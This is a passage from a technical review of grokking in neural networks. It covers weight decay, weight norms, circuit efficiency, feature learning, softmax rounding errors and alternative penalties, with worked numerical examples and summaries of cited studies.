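Networks trained on all the sums and then on a small subset kept perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Forgetting usually comes from training on new examples, but the subset contained none. Test accuracy dropped sharply once the subset was below a certain size, and that size was almost the same for every weight decay strength λ tested. Most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results.

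This is good evidence for the efficiency account. The strength of weight decay can affect how long the switch takes without affecting which solution the network ends up with. The theory also implies that the norm should fall during ungrokking, because the memorising solution then needs a smaller norm than the generalising one, so a falling norm would accompany worse generalisation.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that networks trained on close to the critical amount of data might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six clearly did this. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory allowed semi-grokking without requiring it, and because Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

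The critical size also depends on the weights training starts from. Starting from random weights, a network reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. So the starting weights affect which circuit the network finds, even after very long runs.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the efficiency account, in which stronger weight decay should change only how long generalisation takes. Their networks never generalised on addition modulo 53 with λ = 1, but did with λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising so few sums takes only small weights, so stronger decay is needed to make the general solution preferable. The runs at λ = 1 may also have been too short, in which case the result would fit the efficiency account.

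Circuit efficiency doesn't provide a law for when grokking happens either. Varma and colleagues leave open why the time to grok grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, and why networks learn general circuits more slowly.

### Does the norm fall because the network has generalised?

The efficiency account is consistent with the idea that finding a general solution causes the weight norm to fall, rather than the reverse. Until the network finds that solution, the gradient would keep rebuilding the large weights needed for memorisation.

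In one of the semi-grokking runs, the network trained on 1,532 sums and reached a test accuracy of about 55%, where it stayed for ten million steps. Then the norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. With the paper's usual settings, the decay time is 1,000 steps, so the plateau lasted about 10,000 decay times, which was long enough for decay to shrink any weights the network didn't need. The natural explanation, which Varma and colleagues also suggest, is that the network had found a more efficient circuit. They chose this run as an example, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

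The reversal probably doesn't account for all of the fall in norm. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the norm peaked by step 200 and then fell, while test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the outputs of both circuits grew even as the norm fell. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing weights that contributed to neither circuit. This fits the evidence that much of the norm at memorisation can be left over from random starting weights.

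The clamp experiments also show that the norm can affect when grokking happens, at least in some networks. Circuit efficiency may explain why. If a clamp holds the norm high, the memorising circuit can produce large outputs, so the training loss is already close to zero and switching to the general circuit would lower it very little. The size of the weights can therefore affect how strongly training favours the general solution, and finding that solution in turn allows the weights to shrink further.

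### An objection about AdamW

The efficiency account assumes that the gradient pushes harder on the more efficient circuit. In the comments on Nanda and Lieberum's post, a reader called dsj gave a reason to doubt this for AdamW.

A linear model is trained on 100 examples whose correct output is always 1. Each example has a private weight that affects only its own output, and one shared weight adds to every output. Setting only the private weights to 1 memorises the data, while setting only the shared weight to 1 generalises. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent brings the shared weight to about 0.99, because every example contributes to its gradient. Adam moves all the weights in equal steps, so they all stop at 0.5. Only the shared weight affects the output on an unseen example, so the model trained with Adam outputs 0.5.

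At first, dsj argued that weight decay would slowly move AdamW to the solution that gradient descent finds, which would make grokking a side effect of AdamW. dsj withdrew the argument in January 2023. Decay pulls equally on equal weights, and AdamW rescales the opposing gradients so that they push back equally too. The shared weight therefore gains no advantage, and the model stays at 0.5. In dsj's own test, the model never grokked when trained on the whole training set at every step. With random batches of ten, noisier gradients made the private weights smaller, but they were smaller from the start, so there was still no delayed switch.

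According to dsj, AdamW with weak decay and no batch noise finds something like the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, which need not have the smallest norm. This matters because Varma and colleagues define efficiency by the norm but train with AdamW. Their ungrokking results suggest that AdamW still favours the general circuit in real networks, where each circuit consists of many weights with different gradient histories. But they found this preference by experiment, and it doesn't follow from the update rule alone.

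### Lazy and rich training

Efficiency explains why training might favor the general solution, but not how the network builds it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to the network's late start in learning new features, the internal quantities from which it computes its answers.

In lazy training, a network fits its data while its features stay nearly fixed. Its outputs change almost linearly with its weights:

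f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

In rich training, the features change too. A network can grok if it first fits the training data with features that suit the task poorly, then learns better ones.

The tangent kernel measures how a training step on one example affects the answer to another. It is the product of the two output gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

In the two-weight addition model, the kernel is 2 between 1 + 1 and itself, and 7 between 1 + 1 and 2 + 5, so a small training step on 1 + 1 that raises its answer by 0.02 also raises the answer to 2 + 5 by 0.07. This model is linear in its weights, so its kernel never changes. In a network, the kernel stays nearly constant during lazy training and changes as the network learns features.

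Large starting weights make training lazier, because a small relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why large starting norms delay generalisation in experiments like those in *Omnigrok*. To separate laziness from the norm, they multiplied the network's outputs by a constant, α. Raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it could remove the delay, including in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Some of Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay.

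The effect of output scale isn't the same everywhere, since Singh and colleagues' transformers without LayerNorm showed the opposite.

The amount of data also matters. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic function of D inputs, while a network that learns features can do so with far fewer. Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when the number of examples is between these amounts, where the early features are not good enough but the network can learn better ones.

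### How leftover error builds features

Pracher and colleagues connect this change in features to weight decay. Their theory covers networks whose outputs scale by c^L when all the weights scale by c, trained by gradient descent with squared loss and coupled decay. It starts from the fact that decay keeps the network from fitting its training targets exactly.

To see where the error remains, they split the targets into patterns across the training examples. Each pattern has a kernel strength, Λ, which measures how readily training changes the outputs in that pattern. Patterns that the current features represent poorly have a small Λ. If the kernel stays fixed for a while, the leftover error in a pattern settles at

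σ = −Lλ′y / (Λ + Lλ′)

where y is the size of the pattern in the targets and λ′ is λ adjusted for how the loss averages over examples and outputs. The error is negative because the outputs fall short.

We can check this formula on the two-weight model, which has L = 1, Λ = 2 and y = 2. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.01, which matches the earlier result that the answer to 1 + 1 settles at 1.99.

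The shortfall is much larger where the features are weak. In a two-layer network that Pracher and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97, Lλ′ was about 5.8. By the formula, a pattern of strength 570 would keep about 1% of its error, while one of strength 5.8 would keep half. The network can still have perfect training accuracy, because the right answer only needs to have the largest output.

The leftover error then changes the features. For a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues approximate the change in one pattern's strength as

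dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λ′Λ

where a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the pattern. They assume that a is positive. We can see why that is plausible from a model with two weights whose output is their product, uv. Its kernel is u² + v². If both weights equal s, the output is s² and the kernel is 2s², so raising the output also strengthens the kernel.

The error adjusts quickly and the features change slowly, so Pracher and colleagues insert the settled error into the second equation:

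dΛ/dt = 2λ′[ay/(Λ + 2λ′) − Λ]

The factor λ′ in front determines how fast the features grow. Halving a small λ halves both the leftover error and the speed of this growth. The timescale is 1/(ηλ) training steps, which agrees with the scaling in the paper's grids of trained networks.

Decay alone would only shrink the pattern. Whether the pattern grows depends on y, which comes from the training targets, and on a, which comes from the network's gradients. A pattern absent from the targets has y = 0 and fades. In this account, weight decay controls how quickly the network learns by maintaining some error, and the gradient determines which features the network builds to reduce that error. With random labels, decay would be just as strong, but the features built to reduce the error would not help with unseen sums.

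Pracher and colleagues observed this kind of feature growth in the modulo-97 network. Wave-like patterns in its kernel became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

They also changed the features directly in 40 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same starting weights, training data, η and λ. For the first 3,000 steps, an extra penalty pulled the kernel of one network in each pair toward that of an already trained network. After that, both trained normally. The networks given the penalty reached 50% test accuracy at step 13,528 on average, and the others at step 20,200.

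This is good evidence that the timing depends on a network's features as well as on ηλ. It is weaker evidence for the equations above, because the penalty changed many patterns at once and, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, may have affected other parts of training. For example, it might have changed the weight norm.

The fit to their grid also casts doubt on the equations' quantitative accuracy. The fitted values imply that a pattern's strength has to grow by only about 0.03% for the network to generalise, and that it grows 25 times more slowly than the theory predicts. Pracher and colleagues inferred these values from the boundary between grokking and memorising networks instead of measuring them in the kernel, and don't treat them as actual amounts of feature growth. The equations also follow one pattern at a time and assume that *a* stays constant. The idea that leftover error drives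 feature growth is better supported than these numbers.

### Why accuracy rises suddenly

A smooth change in the weights can produce a jump in accuracy, because a prediction changes only when another answer gets the largest output. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the two tables disagree on every test example, and the stronger one determines the answer. So test accuracy rises from zero to 100% when the general table's share of the combined strength goes from 49% to 51%.

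In a real network, different test examples become correct at different points. Pracher and colleagues treat test accuracy as the share of examples whose tipping point the growing features have already passed. Accuracy rises sharply if the tipping points are close together, as they probably are in modular addition, because the same few waves help with every sum. If the tipping points follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on Λ = 1 with a scale of 0.01, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while Λ grows by only about 4%.

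Tipping points can't be the whole explanation, because test loss also dropped abruptly in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, and loss responds to changes in the outputs even when no prediction changes. They suggest that the growth itself speeds up. Earlier layers must produce a wave and the output layer must read it, and neither helps much without the other, so the gradients on both parts are small at first and increase together. Cleanup then removes the memorising circuit's wrong contributions to the test outputs, and this removal speeds up as the general solution improves.

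A sudden rise may also depend on the task. Varma and colleagues' explanation requires a gap between the memorising and general circuits, with no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency. They expect language models to have many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which differ widely in both respects. Without a clear gap, there is less reason to expect overall performance to jump.

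## Delayed generalisation without weight decay or with a rising norm

If plain gradient descent brings the squared loss to exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and the weights stop changing. Weight decay prevents this by continuing to move the weights. Without it, a network can generalise late only if something else keeps the weights moving, such as a different penalty or training loss that remains after training accuracy reaches 100%.

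Power and colleagues introduced grokking with a curve from a run without weight decay. In several later experiments, the weight norm rose while the network generalised.

### Modular addition with plain gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23. They used squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, and they saw the same curves with most of the other moduli they tried.

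The training set contained 90% of the 529 sums, which left 53 for the test. For most of those 53, the same sum in reverse order was in the training set, so a network could get most of the test right by learning to ignore the order of the numbers. That would still be delayed generalisation, but high test accuracy here is weak evidence that the network had learned addition.

Kumar and colleagues' other example does not have this problem. The network had to learn the square of one particular combination of its inputs, again with plain gradient descent and no penalty. It first fitted a linear function, which made the test loss rise. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its features began to align with the right combination and the test loss fell. The norm rose here too. They describe the early fit as imperfect, so the remaining training error could still change the features.

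### Image classification with a rising norm

Networks don't normally grok on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on it by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and starting from unusually large weights.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) made the norm rise by subtracting a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss, which rewarded large weights. The network had three layers and started from weights eight times the usual size. Golechha trained it for 100,000 steps using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The network still generalised, long after it had fitted its training data, while its norm kept rising.

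The reward was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm, which would be negligible in plain gradient descent, but Adam enlarges small gradients. With Adam's default settings, a weight that receives no gradient from the images would grow by about 0.004% per step because of the reward and shrink by 0.001% per step because of decay. By the end of the run, it would be about 20 times its original size. Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are always blank, so the weights attached to them could grow without affecting the predictions. Some of the rise in norm may therefore have been unrelated to what the network learned.

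Weight decay stayed on in this work's image experiment, and the norm fell in its film-review experiment. In their June paper, Khanh and colleagues inaccurately cite the work as showing grokking without weight decay and with a rising norm on both images and film reviews.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a similar network without weight decay (λ = 0) on 1,000 MNIST images, using AdamW with a learning rate of η = 0.0005 and squared loss. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy climbed after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000, while the norm rose.

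They then continued training to ten million steps. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to about 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. With λ = 0.01, it fell much less. So this network could find a general solution without weight decay, but decay seems to have helped preserve it.

The norm account also fits some results on image data. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an MNIST experiment with 200 images, cross-entropy loss, weight decay of 0.01 and starting weights 100 times the usual size. In this experiment, the improvement on test images came entirely from the fall in norm. The paper adds that this doesn't make a falling norm necessary in other cases.

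### Rounding errors and growing outputs

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic some gradient always remains. But computers round numbers, and Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding can stop a network from learning before it generalises.

The errors arise in the softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of the right answer can round to exactly 1, as in Truong's high clamps, and training on that example then no longer increases the network's output for the right answer.

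Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With larger training sets, the network began to generalise, then stopped when these errors appeared. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits instead of the usual seven, the errors came later and the network generalised further. When trained on only 40% of the sums, it made no progress on the test set even in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the gradients for the right answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradients matter.

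This may explain why Power and colleagues, who trained on half of their table, eventually saw generalisation without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30% of theirs, did not.

To avoid the errors, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, which is x + 1 for positive outputs and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If two possible answers have outputs of 20 and 0, the usual softmax gives the second a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the new function gives it 1/22, or 4.5%. With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on modular addition and sparse parity, and their norms rose substantially.

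The new function prevents rounding errors, but it also leaves a much larger loss on examples that the network already gets right. The experiment therefore shows that changing the loss can replace weight decay, but it does not show that rounding was the only obstacle.

After a network has fitted its data, much of the gradient points along the weight vector. In a bias-free ReLU network, moving in that direction enlarges all the outputs without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimiser to remove this part of the gradient, keeping only g⊥, the part perpendicular to the weights. With this change to plain gradient descent, a network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

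The norm can't fall under this rule, because perpendicular steps lengthen the weight vector. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network must move toward the origin to generalise. It also suggests another role for weight decay. According to Prieto and colleagues, decay opposes the growth of the outputs, and the network generalises only after further growth would reduce the loss by less than it increases the penalty. This fits Truong's finding that the size of the outputs accounts for most of the delay at a high norm.

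Another of Truong's results fits less well, because rounding errors seem to have made networks generalise sooner at a norm 25% above the critical value. The clamp limited the size of the outputs, which may be why the errors didn't stop training, but that doesn't explain why they would make the networks generalise sooner.

Squared loss doesn't reward ever larger outputs, and Prieto and colleagues think this is why Kumar and colleagues' network could grok without weight decay. But they report that networks with more than one hidden layer don't generalise in these settings, so squared loss is not always enough.

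The delay also depends on how easy the training data are to memorise. Prieto and colleagues usually gave the network a separate input for each number. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

### Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights

Other penalties can replace weight decay in producing grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a ReLU network on 40% of the sums modulo 97. Instead of weight decay, they penalised either the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours having many weights at zero, or the sum of each matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices. The networks grokked with either penalty, and weakening it lengthened the delay. With the absolute-value penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights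 rose even though the network generalised.

A two-weight model shows how generalisation can come late while the norm rises. Suppose its only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and answer 4, and the true rule is to double the first input, so the right weights are (2, 0). Starting from zero, gradient descent goes to the minimum-norm solution, (1.6, 0.8), with squared norm V = 3.2. Weak weight decay would leave the model there. A weak penalty on |w₁| + |w₂|, with strength β, moves it along the line of exact fits to (2, 0). The sum of absolute values falls from 2.4 to 2, while V rises from 3.2 to 4.

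This movement takes 2/(ηβ) steps. Notsawo and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide range of penalties. After the model has fitted its data, the penalty takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ) to approach its minimum. If a low penalty goes with good generalisation, the delay scales in the same way. These experiments contradict the claim that the Euclidean norm must fall, but they support the claim that a weak penalty can set the length of the delay.

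Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding layers to a linear network can be enough for gradient descent to find a sparse or low-rank solution without an explicit penalty.

### A delay caused by two learning speeds

Amir (2026) proves in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that generalisation can be delayed arbitrarily long without any penalty or any change in the model's features. It is enough for the model to learn one part of the task quickly and another part, which matters more on the test, slowly.

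The addition model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can illustrate the theorem. Train it on two examples, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, starting from weights (0, 0). Only (1, 1) fits both exactly. Half the squared error is

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(0.01)²(w₂ − 1)²

The second example has such a small input that it hardly affects the loss. Under gradient flow, the weights are

w₁ = 1 − e^(−t)

w₂ = 1 − e^(−0.0001t)

At t = 4.6, w₁ is 0.99 and both training answers are within 0.01 of the right ones. But w₂ is still almost zero, so the model's answer to 2 + 5 is about 2. The answer doesn't round to 7 until t is about 23,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model fits its training data to within 0.01 after 46 steps and generalises after about 230,000. V rises from 0.98 to 1.81 in between.

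Replacing 0.01 with 0.005 in the second example would make the delay about four times as long, and smaller values would lengthen it without limit. Adding weight decay would hurt generalisation. With λ = 0.0001, w₂ would settle at one half, and the answer to 2 + 5 would never get above about 4.5, instead of reaching 7.

The delay depends on what counts as fitting the data. At t = 4.6, the model's output for 0 + 0.01 is almost zero, so the absolute error is small but the relative error is nearly 100%. Amir's theorem has the same limitation, because it requires a training-loss threshold loose enough to ignore the slow part. The test error in this example also falls gradually from the start.

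Amir then constructs a classification task in which test accuracy does jump. The slow part of the model eventually corrects every wrong test answer, all at almost the same time. If the fast part learns at rate 1 and the slow part at rate 0.1, test accuracy rises from zero to 100% around t = 6.9, over an interval of about 0.16. Halving the slow part's learning rate doubles the wait and shortens the rise to about 0.01. Amir chose the test rule to produce this behaviour and doesn't claim that ordinary networks are organised this way.

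### Starting weights, signal strength and the amount of data

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one useful input and many useless ones. Each example belongs to one of two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The useful input is the label multiplied by a small number s, the signal strength, so its sign always gives the correct label. The other d inputs are random noise. With n training examples, the model can fit most of the labels using chance patterns in the noise.

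The model multiplies the useful input by the product of two weights, u and v. Its contribution to the output is c = suv times the label, so c has to grow from a small starting value, c₀, toward 1. Without weight decay, after the model has fitted what it can with the noise, c grows approximately as

dc/dt = 2src(1 − c), with r = (n − d)/n

Here r is the share of the training labels' variation that the noise can't fit. This remaining error drives the growth of c. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to c itself. If the model needs c = c* to reach the target test accuracy, the time it takes is about

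T ≈ ln[(1 − c₀)c* / (c₀(1 − c*))] / (2sr)

The table gives the times from this formula and its extension to weight decay, for n = 400 and a target of 95% test accuracy. The base case has d = 360, s = 0.01, c₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.

| Change from the base case | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,100 |
| Smaller start, c₀ = 0.001 | 4,250 |
| Stronger signal, s = 0.1 | 310 |
| More noise inputs, d = 390 | 13,800 |
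| Weight decay, λ = 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | never |

Gning and Dohmatob checked the theory by simulating the model with d = 360. When the model reached 95% accuracy, it did so at about the predicted time, but it never reached 95% with the weak signal and λ = 0.001. Weight decay slows generalisation here because it also shrinks the weights on the useful input.

If there are more noise inputs than examples, the model can use the noise to fit every label. Without weight decay, no error then remains to strengthen the useful input, and a model that starts with a small c stays near chance on test data. So in this model, late generalisation requires an incomplete fit to the training data.

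The model can also be very sensitive to the amount of data. Removing 1% of the 400 examples lengthens the predicted delay by about 11% with 360 noise inputs and by about 70% with 390, because the number of examples is then close to the number of inputs that can memorise them. Power and colleagues saw an increase of 40 to 50% near the smallest amount of data that worked on their task, which the delay law doesn't explain. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the model shows one way a small loss of data could have such a large effect.

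This model is given the useful input, but a network learning modular addition has to build its own features, so the formula can't predict how long building them would take.

### Different delays at the same norm

Networks with the same norm can generalise at different times if their structures differ. Khanh and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Minegishi and colleagues, a sparse subnetwork generalised sooner than a full network of equal norm.

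This is evidence that the norm alone doesn't set the delay, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The choice of which connections to keep can already contain part of the solution, and the individual weights also differ in size. A subnetwork with a quarter of the connections needs weights twice as large on average to have the same norm. The result agrees with Pracher and colleagues' experiment, in which early training toward better features made networks generalise sooner with the same η and λ.

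### Where the norm account still applies

Khanh and colleagues address several of these cases in their June paper. They no longer claim that the norm controls grokking everywhere, but they think it sets the timing where the size of the weights determines the size of the outputs. They expect its influence to weaken in networks with normalisation layers, under penalties that favour something other than a small Euclidean norm, and on tasks where many solutions with different norms generalise.

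These exceptions cover the results of Notsawo and colleagues, but not all the others. Kumar and colleagues' network and Prieto and colleagues' network with two hidden layers both learned modular addition without normalisation layers or any penalty, so the account also has to exclude training without weight decay.

The theorem in the group's March paper rules out a delay when the norm at memorisation is no higher than the final norm. In the cases above, the networks fitted their data and then generalised as their norms rose. The theorem concerns training with weight decay, so these cases don't contradict it, but they mean it can't be a general law of grokking.

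Delayed generalisation can therefore occur without weight decay, but weight decay can still set the length of the delay in networks that use it. In Kim's experiments and the grids of Pracher and colleagues, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Neither grokking without weight decay nor a sparsity penalty that works at its own rate changes that result.

If remaining training error and weight decay both move a network toward the general solution, the faster process should largely determine the delay. As λ is lowered, the delay would then grow in proportion to 1/λ before levelling off near the time the network needs to generalise without decay. If the network never generalises without decay, the delay would keep growing. In a case like Gning and Dohmatob's model, where decay works against the right solution, lowering λ would shorten the delay instead.

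Training the same network at several values of λ down to zero, with enough time at each, could distinguish these possibilities. When Nanda and Lieberum lowered λ, the grokking time grew somewhat less than 1/λ scaling predicts. A second process would make the growth smaller in this way, but a single comparison is not enough to establish that a second process was present.
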